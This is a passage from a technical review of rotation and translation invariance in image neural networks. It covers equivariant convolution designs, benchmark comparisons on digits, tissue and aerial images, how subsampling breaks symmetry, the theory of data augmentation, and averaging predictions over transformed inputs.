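During training, the network learns how much of each pattern to use. Some error remains because the computer samples the patterns on a square grid, where waves that oscillate too quickly around a small ring alias into slower ones. Weiler and Cesa discard those waves and, in their experiments on photographs with 45-degree turns, use 5 × 5 filters instead of 3 × 3. Equivariance at these angles is still only approximate, and turning the image itself also requires interpolation.

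### Rotated digits

Researchers have long compared these designs on rotated MNIST, which has 12,000 handwritten digits for training and validation and 50,000 for testing, each turned by a random angle.

| Network | Built-in symmetry | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, Cohen and Welling | None | 5.03% |
| First group convolution network, Cohen and Welling | 4 rotations | 2.28% |
| Ordinary network, Weiler and Cesa | None | 2.87% |
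| E(2)-CNN, standard size | 4 rotations | 1.02% |
| E(2)-CNN, standard size | 8 rotations | 0.84% |
| E(2)-CNN, standard size | 12 rotations | 0.80% |
| E(2)-CNN, best version | 16 rotations, with reflections in all but the last layers | 0.68% |
| Pretrained transformer, Gruver and colleagues | None | 1.14% |

E(2)-CNN is Weiler and Cesa's family of steerable networks, named after the group of all shifts, rotations and reflections of the plane. With the same four rotations as the first group convolution network, it lowered the error from 2.28% to 1.02%, so most of its lead must come from the rest of the design and the training rather than from finer angles. Going from 4 to 12 rotations removed another 0.2 percentage points, and using more than 12 brought no clear gain in the standard version.

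Gruver and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images and trained it further on the rotated digits. Its error rate of 1.14% is far lower than that of the first group convolution network. Pretraining can thus replace much of the built-in symmetry on this test, although the best E(2)-CNN still makes about 40% fewer errors. Gruver and colleagues expect built-in symmetry to remain valuable where it must be exact or extend beyond the training data, as with molecules.

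### Tissue slides

On tissue images, the benefit is large when training includes no rotated copies. *Equi-ViT* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained several networks without geometric augmentation to recognise nine types of tissue in images of colon samples, then tested them on images rotated in steps of 10 degrees. The last column gives the mean accuracy over all angles and its standard deviation.

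| Network | Weights | Memory | Accuracy, unrotated | Accuracy, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 3.4 GB | 93.7% | 87.3 ± 5.1% |
| E(2)-CNN, 16 layers | 10.8 million | 20.9 GB | 93.8% | 92.5 ± 3.5% |
| ResNet-18 with ring-shaped filters | 3.9 million | 6.2 GB | 95.6% | 95.2 ± 0.2% |
| Plain vision transformer | 85 million | 10.8 GB | 88.2% | 83.1 ± 6.9% |
| Transformer, steerable first stage | 94 million | 28.4 GB | 85.5% | 74.5 ± 5.1% |
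| Transformer, ring-shaped first stage | 86 million | 10.9 GB | 87.0% | 86.8 ± 0.6% |

The E(2)-CNN had about as many weights as ResNet-18 but used six times as much memory, and its accuracy still varied with the angle. The ring-shaped filters look nearly the same at every angle, like the symmetric filters that did so badly on digits. They may do better here because texture is a strong clue to tissue type, while recognizing a digit depends on how its strokes are arranged.

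The network with a steerable first stage did worse than the plain transformer. The team attributes this to the stage's restriction to a few fixed angles, but the transformer after it was also an ordinary one, and an equivariant first layer does not guarantee that later layers are equivariant. The table also does not show that built-in symmetry beats augmentation, since none of the networks was trained on rotated images.

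In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (November 2026), Chen, Foit and colleagues tested built-in symmetry against scale. They trained a network from scratch with 12 million weights and all eight symmetries of the square built in. They compared it with nine models pretrained on tissue images, which have between 28 million and 1.1 billion weights. They scored each model by averaging its accuracy on each class.

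| Task | Symmetric network | Nine pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| 31 tissue classes from many organs | 69.6% | 57.9–79.4% |
| 9 colon tissue classes, colours standardised | 94.3% | 91.6–95.5% |
| The same 9 classes, original colours | 72.6% | 76.4–94.4% |
| 2 types of colon polyp | 72.3% | 59.0–86.7% |

The small network beat four of the nine models on colon tissue with standardised colours, but only one on the 31-class task and none on colon tissue with the original colours. Staining varies between laboratories, and building in rotational symmetry does not help a network handle that variation. The team calls the comparison uncontrolled because the networks differ in design and size, and because only a linear classifier was trained on top of the pretrained models' fixed features.

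### Aerial images

A ship or vehicle seen from above can point in any direction, so aerial images also suit built-in rotation symmetry. Here the last stage of the network usually predicts both an object's category, which should be invariant, and a box around the object, which should be equivariant. *S3E-Det* (2026) criticises earlier rotation-equivariant detectors for leaving this stage unconstrained, because the final predictions can then lose the structure of the equivariant features. It uses separate rules for categories and boxes.

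Recent work still uses the established components. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReDiffDet*, describe a detector in which a small network proposes the positions and sizes of boxes and a denoising process refines them step by step. They prove that each refinement step is equivariant to rotation if the network that guides it is. To meet this condition, they use the feature-extracting layers of ReDet, an earlier detector built on group convolutions. The proof covers all angles, but group convolutions on a pixel grid are exact only for quarter turns, so the complete detector is only approximately equivariant at other angles. For labelling individual pixels, *Accelerated Rotation-Invariant Convolution for UAV Image Segmentation* (2025) cites a network with 45-degree symmetry that improved deforestation mapping.

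### Subsampling can break rotation symmetry

In the tissue comparison of November 2026, averaging the symmetric network's predictions over all eight versions of each image changed its accuracy by up to 0.2 points. An exactly invariant network's accuracy would not have changed. The difference may be due to rounding errors, or to subsampling, which can break rotation symmetry as well as shift symmetry.

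Max-pooling with a window and stride of 2 reduces the row 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 2, 4 and never reaches the 5. If a half turn reverses the row, pooling gives 5, 3 instead of 4, 2. Cohen and Welling show that, in theory, subsampling can preserve all four rotations, together with shifts by multiples of the stride, if the sampling grid rotates onto itself. In practice it may not, because software starts the grid at the top left corner of the image, and a rotation moves that corner.

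Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, derive the condition for the two grids to match. For an input of width i, a window of width k and a stride of s, the last window starts at s⌊(i − k)/s⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Seen from the opposite edge, the grid is the same only if that window ends exactly at the edge:

s⌊(i − k)/s⌋ = i − k, or (i − k) mod s = 0

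Every layer has to meet this condition. With a 3 × 3 filter and a stride of 2, an image 33 pixels wide meets it, but one 32 pixels wide does not. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a small group convolution network to distinguish an image from a copy rotated by 90 degrees, which an invariant network cannot do. The network succeeded perfectly with 32-pixel images and failed with 33-pixel images.

Networks can also learn to use this flaw without being explicitly trained to do so. During training on ImageNet, the equivariance error in the last stage of a group convolution network rose above its value before training. The error also rose late in the network on PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images in which orientation should carry no information. To measure the consequences, the team adjusted the input size to make networks exactly or approximately equivariant, then tested them on images in the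 usual orientation and at all four quarter turns.

| Data set | Usual orientation: ordinary | Approximate | Exact | Four quarter turns: ordinary | Approximate | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon | 85.4% | 87.5% | 87.4% | 82.4% | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.2% | 94.8% | 93.4% | 52.7% | 79.2% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 75.0% | 72.3% | 38.6% | 58.8% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet | 70.0% | 72.5% | 72.6% | 48.1% | 60.0% | 72.6% |

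The exact networks score the same in both tests, as expected. On CIFAR-10, the approximate network loses more than 15 points when the images are rotated, so a network described as using group convolution may not be exactly invariant. Anyone who needs exact invariance should check the condition at every layer and test the network on all the quarter turns.

Changing the input size is the simplest repair. *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection* (2025) instead inserts an extra convolution before each layer with a stride of 2. This convolution has a 4 × 4 filter, one pixel of padding and a stride of 1, so it shrinks a map of even width by one pixel. The strided layer therefore receives an odd width, but its output size stays the same. *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (2021) redesigns the subsampling step to preserve exact equivariance, first for shifts and then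 for any group, but Edixhoven and colleagues note that this takes more computation.

### Relaxing the symmetry

Exact symmetry can discard useful information about orientation when images are upright. The approximate networks in the last table did better than the exact ones on upright CIFAR images because they could still make some use of orientation. But small features such as edges occur at every angle even in upright photographs. Weiler and Cesa therefore build full symmetry into the early layers and relax it later. From a chosen depth onwards, the network treats the maps for different orientations as ordinary channels, with no rule linking their weights.

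They tested this on upright handwritten digits, using 16 rotations with reflections. The error was 0.82% without built-in symmetry, 0.79% with symmetry in the first layer only, and 0.68% with symmetry in the first five. Keeping the symmetry through the last layer raised the error to 1.68%, because the network could no longer use orientation to separate digits such as 6 and 9.

Reflections helped in the same way on the rotated digits. A mirrored digit is usually not a valid digit, but its strokes and curves are still ordinary. The best network in the comparison above therefore used reflections in its early layers and dropped them before the end.

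Networks for photographs could have more symmetry built in without losing accuracy. Weiler and Cesa rebuilt a wide version of ResNet so that each of its three blocks could have a different symmetry. All the rebuilt networks in the table have reflection symmetry in all three blocks.

| Rotations in the three blocks | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no reflections | 3.87% | 18.80% |
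| None, none, none | 3.36% | 17.97% |
| 8, 4, none, with about as many feature maps as the ordinary network | 3.28% | 17.42% |
| 8, 4, none | 3.13% | 16.76% |
| 8, 4, 4 | 2.91% | 16.22% |

The last network is designed to ignore quarter turns completely, and it still did best on upright photographs. Ignoring rotation would confuse a 6 with a 9, but not a cat with a lorry. Part of the gain comes from extra computation, because most of these networks have more feature maps than the original. The network in the third row controls for this and still improves on the original. On STL-10, which has only 5,000 training photographs but at a higher resolution, the 8, 4, none design lowered the error from 12.7% to 9.8%.

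The right depth for relaxing the symmetry therefore depends on the classes, and finding it usually takes trial and error. *Learning Layer-wise Equivariances Automatically using Gradients* (2023) instead learns during training how strongly to apply the symmetry in each layer, from strict equivariance to no constraint. It sets the strength using a Bayesian criterion that weighs fit against complexity.

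## Training on transformed copies of the data

Data augmentation changes a network's training data without changing its design. It works with any architecture and any transformation that a program can apply. Unlike an exactly invariant design, it does not guarantee invariance on new images, and experiments have given conflicting results about how far the learned invariance extends.

### The augmented objective

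Let f_w be a network with weights w, and let ℓ be the loss on one example. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ):

R(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Augmentation replaces the loss on each example with its average over that example's orbit:

R̄(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ E_g[ℓ(f_w(gxᵢ), yᵢ)]

Here E_g is the average over transformations g drawn at random from the group. For the eight symmetries of the square, it is the mean of eight losses. For a continuous group, such as all rotations, a program cannot add up every case, so it samples. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, describe the usual procedure:

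1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
2. Draw a new random transformation for each example and apply it.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the transformed examples, using the original labels.
4. Take a small step against the gradient, and return to step 1.

The gradient in step 3, averaged over all possible draws, equals the gradient of R̄. The procedure therefore minimises R̄ just as ordinary stochastic gradient descent minimises R. The transformation is the only computation added to each step. Training for 100 passes through the data uses 100 randomly drawn versions of every image.

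The training objective averages the network's losses over the transformed copies of each image, rather than averaging its predictions. Training on this objective pushes the network to classify every copy correctly, but it doesn't restrict the weights to values that make the network invariant.

### Lower variance when the symmetry holds

Chen and colleagues explain the benefit of augmentation as a reduction in variance. For fixed weights, let h(x) be the loss on an example and h̄(x) its average over the orbit. If the data have distribution symmetry, so that original and transformed versions are equally common, then

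Var[h(X)] = Var[h̄(X)] + E[Var_g h(gX)]

The two terms on the right are the variation between orbits and the average variation within them. Augmentation removes the variation within orbits. Suppose that a data set contains only cups and lamps, each facing left or right equally often:

| Object | Loss, facing left | Loss, facing right | Orbit average | Variance within the orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
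| Cup | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Lamp | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The four losses have a variance of 3.5, which is the sum of the variance of the two orbit averages (1) and the average variance within the orbits (2.5). With n independent examples, averaging over orbits reduces the variance of the training loss, as an estimate of the loss on new data, from 3.5/n to 1/n. Adding mirrored copies therefore reduces this variance as much as having 3.5 times as many photographs would. A network whose output already stayed the same under mirroring would have no variation within orbits, so the copies would not reduce its variance. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) builds on the same result to bound the error of augmented networks on new data.

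If the data contain more left-facing cups than right-facing ones, the orbit average has a different mean from the original loss, and augmentation adds bias. Chen and colleagues show that the effect of augmentation then depends on the variation within orbits and the distance between the original and transformed data. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, describe a similar trade-off in terms of the greatest distance the transformations can move any input. Larger movements make it harder for the network to memorise individual examples, but they also make the data less realistic, add bias and make the result more sensitive to the choice of transformations.

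Augmentation can also be less efficient than building in the symmetry, even if the symmetry is exact. Chen and colleagues prove this for maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Averaging the likelihood over all transformed copies of each example sometimes gives less precise estimates than searching only among invariant models.

### Exact symmetry on average over training runs

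A single trained network is rarely exactly invariant, but the average prediction over many training runs can be. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) proves that when infinitely wide networks train on all transformed copies of the data, their average prediction is equivariant for every input and at every stage of training. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) shows that the result also holds for networks of finite width, and extends it to stochastic gradient descent with randomly drawn transformations.

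Mirroring shows why this works. Let g be the reflection, and let gw be the weights w with every filter mirrored. In a suitable design, a network with mirrored filters treats a mirrored image exactly as the original network treats the original image:

f_gw(gx) = f_w(x)

The augmented loss includes both versions of every training image, so it is the same for w and gw. If w and gw are equally likely at the start, they remain equally likely throughout training. The average prediction F over all possible runs is therefore invariant:

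F(gx) = E_w[f_w(gx)] = E_w[f_gw(gx)] = E_w[f_w(x)] = F(x)

One training run may produce a network that misclassifies left-facing cups, while an equally likely run produces one that misclassifies right-facing cups to the same degree. Someone who trains a single network gets only one of the two.

A real ensemble has only a few members, so their errors don't cancel completely, and each member must be trained separately. Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, instead learn a distribution over weights in a single training run. They prove that a symmetric starting distribution stays symmetric under certain conditions. At test time, they average T networks drawn from the distribution, and their bound on the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

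### How many transformations are enough

Sometimes one must fix the set of transformations in advance, for example because each copy takes a long time to compute. *Data Augmentation* analyses this case for a class of linear models. Let r be the number of independent functions that the model combines, r_inv the number of independent invariant functions among their combinations, and n the number of examples. With a random set S of |S| transformations, the expected squared error is, up to constant factors,

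r_inv/n + r/(n|S|)

The error is about r/n without augmentation and about r_inv/n with augmentation over the whole group. The table shows these values, with constants left out, for r = 1,000, r_inv = 50 and n = 10,000.

| Transformations | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.006 |
| Whole group | 0.005 |

Most of the gain comes from the first r/r_inv transformations (20 here), even if the group is infinite. Reusing one random set for many tasks requires the set to be larger by a logarithmic factor.

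Symmetry improves more slowly than accuracy. *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models* (Klintebäck, Ortner and Silberman, 2026) measures how far a fitted function is from its average over the group. With T random rotations, this error falls roughly as 1/√T, so reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many rotations. A model can therefore come close to its best accuracy while still noticeably asymmetric.

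Carefully chosen rotations do better for polynomial models. In the plane, averaging over T equally spaced angles exactly cancels any wave with 1 to T − 1 cycles per turn. Ten angles, 36 degrees apart, therefore make a polynomial model of degree 9 exactly invariant. In three dimensions, the number of rotations required grows at least as fast as the cube of the degree. Klintebäck and colleagues list sets of 300 rotations for degree 9 and 12,648 for degree 21. A set that is too small for the model's degree may not reduce the error at all. The guarantee doesn't apply to ordinary ReLU networks, because they are not polynomials.

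How much asymmetry matters depends on the application. Klintebäck and colleagues simulated three particles on a circle over 10 million time steps, and a slight asymmetry in the energy function quickly destroyed the conservation of angular momentum. Asymmetry matters less when finding a stable arrangement of particles, because a small error in the energy changes the answer only slightly. Image classification is more like finding a stable arrangement, since a small error changes the predicted class only when two classes are nearly tied.

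### Why a low training loss is not enough

The augmented loss covers only the orbits of the training images. If the loss reaches zero, the network gives every version of every training image the correct label. The loss does not constrain the network on the orbit of a new image, so whether the network is invariant there depends on how it generalises.

Azulay and Weiss call a system *fully* translation-invariant if its output stays the same when any pattern is shifted, and *partially* invariant if this holds only for patterns like its training data. A classifier that uses only the strength of each wave in the image, not its position, is fully invariant. Augmentation does not favor either kind of system, since both have the same loss on the training set.

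The distinction matters because photographs are not a random sample of possible views. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers and found that nearly all the photographs show the dog's face in a centred close-up. Across the data set, they found strong biases in the position and size of objects, which they call *photographer's bias*. A network can fit such photographs even if it is invariant only within a narrow range of positions and sizes.

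To test this, they scored 1,000 ImageNet photographs by *typicality*. They represented each photograph by the averaged features from the end of ResNet-50, found the ten most similar training images, and took the mean correlation with them. A close-up of a dog scores high, while a distant dog among other objects scores low. They then moved the crop window by one pixel. The predicted class almost never changed for the most typical photographs, but it changed for nearly 30% of the least typical ones. Three different networks gave similar results. The networks had trained with random crops, so unfamiliarity with this kind of shift cannot explain the difference.

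Atypical photographs are also harder to classify, and when two classes are nearly tied, the prediction flips easily. The mean absolute change in probability was also higher for these photographs, but this measure too is largest when the network is unsure. Part of the effect may therefore reflect uncertainty rather than a lack of invariance. Uncertainty probably doesn't explain all of it, because Azulay and Weiss found that typicality predicted sensitivity better than another network's confidence did. The survey of 410 networks also found larger equivariance errors on images less like the training set.

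Azulay and Weiss also trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, with images randomly shrunk and moved on a black background, and with images randomly enlarged and cropped. They then tested each network with one-pixel shifts at a range of image sizes. Augmentation improved stability mainly within the range of transformations used in training. Each augmented network was less stable on the kind of images used to train the other. Azulay and Weiss saw no sign that either network had learned translation invariance in general.

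### Recognising objects in new places

Other experiments found that invariance can extend to new objects. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trained networks to recognise objects at one place and tested them on the same objects elsewhere. During training, each 50-pixel-wide object appeared at the left edge of a black 224 × 224-pixel canvas, where all networks reached at least 95% accuracy.

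Networks trained from random weights usually failed at other places, with DenseNet-121 as the main exception. Networks pretrained on ImageNet did better in every comparison. On 26 handwritten letters, VGG-16 averaged 84% accuracy over the whole canvas with ImageNet pretraining and about 5% without it, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing. Anti-aliased pooling and full padding, which other researchers had designed to improve shift invariance, gave much smaller gains.

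Biscione and Bowers suspected that the networks had learned to ignore position from random cropping during ImageNet training, so they replaced ImageNet with simple data sets in which each object appeared all over the canvas. A VGG-16 network trained this way on letters, and then on digits in only one position, recognised the digits in other positions with 96.8% accuracy. Training on simple objects did not always prepare a network for more complex ones, however; digits, for example, were poor preparation for clothing and three-dimensional objects.

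Further training can also damage the invariance. Networks trained first on three-dimensional objects all over the canvas, and then on the same objects at one place, recognised them across the canvas only 79.6% of the time. Biscione and Bowers compared the networks' internal features to see whether the invariance had been there before this extra training. On their scale, 1 means shifting an object leaves the features the same, and 0 means they change as much as if it were a different object. Networks with random weights nearly always scored below 0.2. After training on one fully shifted data set, they averaged 0.83 on data sets they had never seen. Training on objects at a single place then lowered the score.

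The invariance also depended on how the training objects were arranged:

- When each of nine regions of the canvas contained only two of 18 letters, the network did not recognise letters outside their own regions, although it had seen letters everywhere.
- When one quarter of the canvas stayed empty, the network recognised letters there only partly.
- When some letters appeared only in that quarter and the others only in the rest, the network recognised each letter only where it had appeared.
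- When some letters appeared everywhere and others only in that quarter, the network did not fully generalise the restricted letters to the rest of the canvas.

In all but the second arrangement, position helps to predict the letter, so training rewards a network for using it. In the successful experiments, the new objects all appeared at the same place, so position did not help to tell them apart. This difference may explain why invariance spread in one case and not in the other. It suggests shifting every class over the same range when preparing a data set.

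### Variation already in the data

In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) asked how much invariance comes from the network's design, from augmentation and from the photographs themselves. They compared trained and untrained versions of an 18-layer ResNet and a vision transformer. For each transformation, they measured how far it moved the features, relative to the distance between the features of two unrelated images.

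Training made the features of both networks more stable under shifts, even without augmentation. Adding random crops and flips improved this stability only slightly and barely affected stability under changes of scale. Training reduced stability under rotation and shear. Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that networks mostly learn invariance to the variations that are common in their training data. In ImageNet, similar objects appear in many positions, but objects such as buses rarely appear upside down.

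Augmentation still had a large effect on accuracy. The standard random crop varies both position and size. The team separated these two parts and trained the ResNet on ImageNet with each.

| Augmentation in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Crop of random size, always at the centre | 67.8% |
| Crop of fixed size, at a random position | 67.9% |
| Shift of up to 30% of the image | 69.1% |
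| The same shift, then a centre crop of random size | 69.3% |
| Standard random crop | 70.1% |

Shifts alone provide 5.6 of the 6.6 percentage points that the standard crop adds, even though convolution is designed to handle shifts. The gain may not come from invariance, because augmentation also makes individual training images harder to memorise.

### Transformers beyond the trained range

The strongest evidence for learning beyond the trained range comes from a study of three-dimensional shapes. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify point clouds, which are lists of points on an object's surface. They tested these transformers, which had two layers and about 51,000 weights, on transformations larger than any in the training data.

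| Transformation | Range in training | Range in the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, with or without reflection | 0–90 degrees | 90–180 degrees |
| Shift | 0–1.5 units | 1.5–3 units |
| Enlargement | 1–1.5 times | 1.5–2 times |

The objects' coordinates originally ran from −1 to 1, so the larger shifts moved them well away from their usual place. The transformers handled the larger enlargements easily and remained accurate under the larger rotations. Shifts were the hardest. PointNet, a point-cloud network with modules that align its input, did slightly better overall. DeepSets, a simpler design, did much worse and was barely better than guessing under the larger shifts.

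The trained transformers contained simple rules that explain these results. Attention compares points xᵢ and xⱼ through products of their coordinates, and a rotation Q leaves the ordinary product unchanged:

(Qxᵢ)ᵀ(Qxⱼ) = xᵢᵀxⱼ

A network that relies on such products at small angles remains invariant at large ones. In the trained models, the attention weights indeed hardly changed when the object rotated. For shifts, attention often focused on a single landmark point, and its output pointed in the opposite direction to the existing features. This fits a network that subtracts the landmark's position from every other point. A shift by t then cancels out:

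(xᵢ + t) − (x₁ + t) = xᵢ − x₁

For enlargement, the normalisation layers divide out the common factor.

Combinations of shifts, rotations and enlargements were harder for the transformers to learn than each one alone. A rotation in space has three degrees of freedom, while a rotation with a shift has six, so the same number of random copies covers the possibilities more thinly. Transformations that change angles, such as shear, were harder still, even with many copies. Santos-Escriche and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that augmentation always works as well as built-in symmetry.

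### Why the experiments reach different conclusions

Azulay and Weiss count every change in the predicted class after a one-pixel shift, whereas Biscione and Bowers measure average accuracy across a canvas. A network can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, if accuracy is 84% both before and after a shift, up to 32% of the predictions could still have changed. In the canvas experiment, when ResNet-50 started from random weights, its accuracy varied in a fine checkerboard pattern, which Biscione and Bowers link to the network's strides.

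The test inputs also differ. The canvas experiment moves familiar objects over a plain background, which removes most of the difficulty that unusual scenes pose. Bouchacourt and colleagues mainly describe invariance across all of ImageNet, so typical photographs dominate their results and a weakness on rare, atypical ones would be hard to see. Azulay and Weiss's findings concern those rare cases.

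Invariance is easier to learn from point clouds than from images. A point-cloud network receives exact coordinates, so one subtraction or product gives the right answer for every shift or rotation. An image network receives a shifted or rotated photograph as new pixel values on a fixed grid, and each stride adds aliasing. Extrapolation in point clouds is therefore weak evidence that an image network trained on rotations of up to 90 degrees will handle larger ones. Santos-Escriche and colleagues say that images still need testing.

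Varied training data can teach an image network to recognise objects in many positions, including objects that are new to it. Its predictions can still change when an image shifts slightly, especially if the photograph is unusual. Training this way helps most reliably within the range of transformations used in training.

### Practical choices

The range of transformations used in training should cover all those that will occur in use, because the network's performance outside that range is uncertain. The range should stop where labels start to change, which happens sooner for some classes than for others. How often each transformation is applied also matters. Bouchacourt and colleagues kept the range of random crops fixed at 8% to 100% of the image, but changed how often they drew small crops. The averages in the table follow from the distributions they used.

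| Average share of the image kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 92% | 69.3% |
| 69% | 70.2% |
| 54% (standard) | 70.1% |
| 39% | 69.5% |
| 31% | 68.8% |
| 16% | 63.7% |

When most crops are small, augmentation loses almost all its benefit because objects look much larger in training than in the test images. Using mostly large crops gives the network too little variation in object size.

Rescaling, shifts by a fraction of a pixel and most rotations need interpolation, which usually blurs the image a little. Each round adds blur, so it is best to combine the transformations and interpolate once. If the program rotates every training image by a random angle, the network trains only on blurred images but may receive sharp ones in use. Leaving some training images unrotated avoids this mismatch.

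**Borders.** Rotating a square image leaves empty corners, and shifting it leaves an empty strip. Since the CIFAR-10 networks' stability under one procedure did not carry over to another, training with black borders may not help with images that have none. Where possible, the program should transform a larger image and then crop it. For a 224 × 224 crop at any angle, the source must be at least 317 pixels on each side, because the diagonal of a square is about 1.41 times its side. If no larger image exists, the borders in the training images should look like those in the images the network will be used on.

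**Number of copies.** Drawing a new transformation each time an image is used is the best default, since it needs no extra storage and the variety keeps growing during training. For a small group, such as the eight symmetries of the square, a fixed set can include every member. If a fixed set of rotations in the plane must be small, equally spaced angles are better than random ones. More copies eventually stop improving accuracy, so it makes sense to add more only while accuracy or consistency on held-out images still rises.

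An average over typical photographs can hide most of the failures. To reveal them, one can rank held-out images by their similarity to the nearest training images, as Azulay and Weiss did, and report consistency separately for the least similar fifth. Testing slightly beyond the range of transformations used in training also shows how quickly performance drops there. These tests are worth repeating whenever the network is later trained on new data, because training on objects in a single position can undo invariance it had already learned.

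## Averaging predictions over transformed inputs

Averaging a network's predictions over a symmetry group guarantees invariance to the transformations in that group, for any network and any input, without changing the weights. Training on transformed copies makes a network more stable but doesn't guarantee invariance on new images. Averaging requires running the network once for each member of the group, and the averaged prediction can be less accurate than the single prediction it replaces.

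### The group average

For a finite group G with |G| members, the *group average* of a network f is

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f(gx)

where the sum runs over all g in G. As noted earlier, this average is exactly invariant, because transforming the input by a member u only changes the order of the terms:

f̄(ux) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f(gux) = f̄(x)

The proof requires only that f give the same output for the same input, so it holds even for a network with random weights.

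This argument assumes that the program uses every transformation in the group, and that transforming an image by u and then by g gives exactly the same pixels as transforming it once by gu. Quarter turns and reflections of a square image meet the second condition because they only rearrange pixels. Turns of 45 degrees do not, because they interpolate between pixels and push the corners out of the frame.

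The table gives invented probabilities for the true class in a two-class problem. The network classifies each image in all eight orientations of the square.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | 0°, mirrored | 90°, mirrored | 180°, mirrored | 270°, mirrored | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A, arriving upright | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6625 |
| Image A, arriving turned by 90° | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6625 |
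| Image B, arriving upright | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

A single prediction for image A is wrong in three of the eight orientations, where the probability is below 0.5. The mean is 0.6625 whatever the image's orientation, so averaging corrects all three errors. For image B, the network is right when the image is upright but wrong in most other orientations, as might happen if it had trained only on upright images. The mean is 0.45, so averaging makes the prediction wrong in every orientation, including upright.

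Training on rotated images may not make a network's predictions invariant to rotation for unfamiliar kinds of images. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits rotated by random multiples of 90 degrees and measured how much the outputs varied across the four rotations of an image. During training, this variation fell for new digits but rose for pictures of clothing, which the networks had never seen. Averaging the outputs over the four rotations would have made the variation zero for both.

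The same paper also reports an experiment that averaged predictions during training, over a few random angles at a time. The loss of the individual predictions then rose as training went on, and only the average had a low loss. A network trained this way therefore still needs averaging when it is used.

### Ten crops and limited ranges

Averaging over several crops of a photograph became standard after *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton cut five 224 × 224 pixel patches from the corners and centre of each photograph, added the mirror image of each patch, and averaged the ten predictions.

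Ten-crop averaging is exactly invariant to left-right mirroring, because mirroring the photograph produces the same ten patches in a different order. It is not exactly invariant to shifts. Consider only the horizontal positions in a photograph 256 pixels wide, and let s(a) be the network's output for a crop that starts at pixel a. The average is

[s(0) + s(16) + s(32)] / 3

If the scene moves one pixel to the right, the same crop windows show different content, and the average becomes

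[s(−1) + s(15) + s(31)] / 3

The two averages have no term in common, and s(−1) includes a strip of the scene that was outside the original photograph. Averaging still reduces abrupt changes. If a one-pixel shift changes the prediction for only one crop in ten, the mean changes by a tenth as much.

Averaging over a limited range of angles has a similar weakness, since turning the input brings in angles from outside the range. When the input turns by δ, the averages over angles from −θ to θ before and after the turn share all but a fraction δ/(2θ) of their angles. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the two averages can differ by at most that fraction. With a range of 15 degrees either way, a 3-degree turn can change the averaged probability by up to 0.1. The same bound applies to ranges that a method such as Augerino has learned.

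Random sampling also makes the average inexact. In *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning*, Foster, Pukdee and Rainforth (2020) show that averaging a network's internal features over M randomly transformed copies of each input divides the variance caused by the transformations by M, so the typical error falls as 1/√M. For image A, the eight probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.23. The standard deviation of the mean is 0.11 with four random draws and still 0.02 with 100. Running the network once on each of the eight orientations removes this error.

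### Undoing the transformation for image outputs

If the output is itself an image, it should turn with the input. Averaging the outputs as they stand would superimpose eight differently oriented pictures. A network that simply copied its input would turn the row 1, 2, 3 and its mirror image 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 2. The remedy is to undo each transformation before averaging:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g g⁻¹ f(gx)

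Benton and colleagues prove that this average is equivariant. With h = gu, and therefore g⁻¹ = uh⁻¹,

f̄(ux) = (1/|G|) Σ_g g⁻¹ f(gux) = (1/|G|) Σ_h uh⁻¹ f(hx) = u f̄(x)

The last step takes u outside the sum, which is valid because rotating an average of images gives the same result as averaging the rotated images.

Norouzi Kandalan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Super-Resolution of Solar Magnetograms via Adaptive Stratified Ensemble Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, use this method on maps of the Sun's magnetic field. Their networks enlarge maps from an older space instrument, from 64 × 64 pixels to 256 × 256, to match the detail of its successor. For each map, the program works as follows:

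1. Make all eight rotated and mirrored versions of the map.
2. Enlarge each version with the same network.
3. Turn and mirror the eight results back to the original orientation.
4. Average them pixel by pixel.

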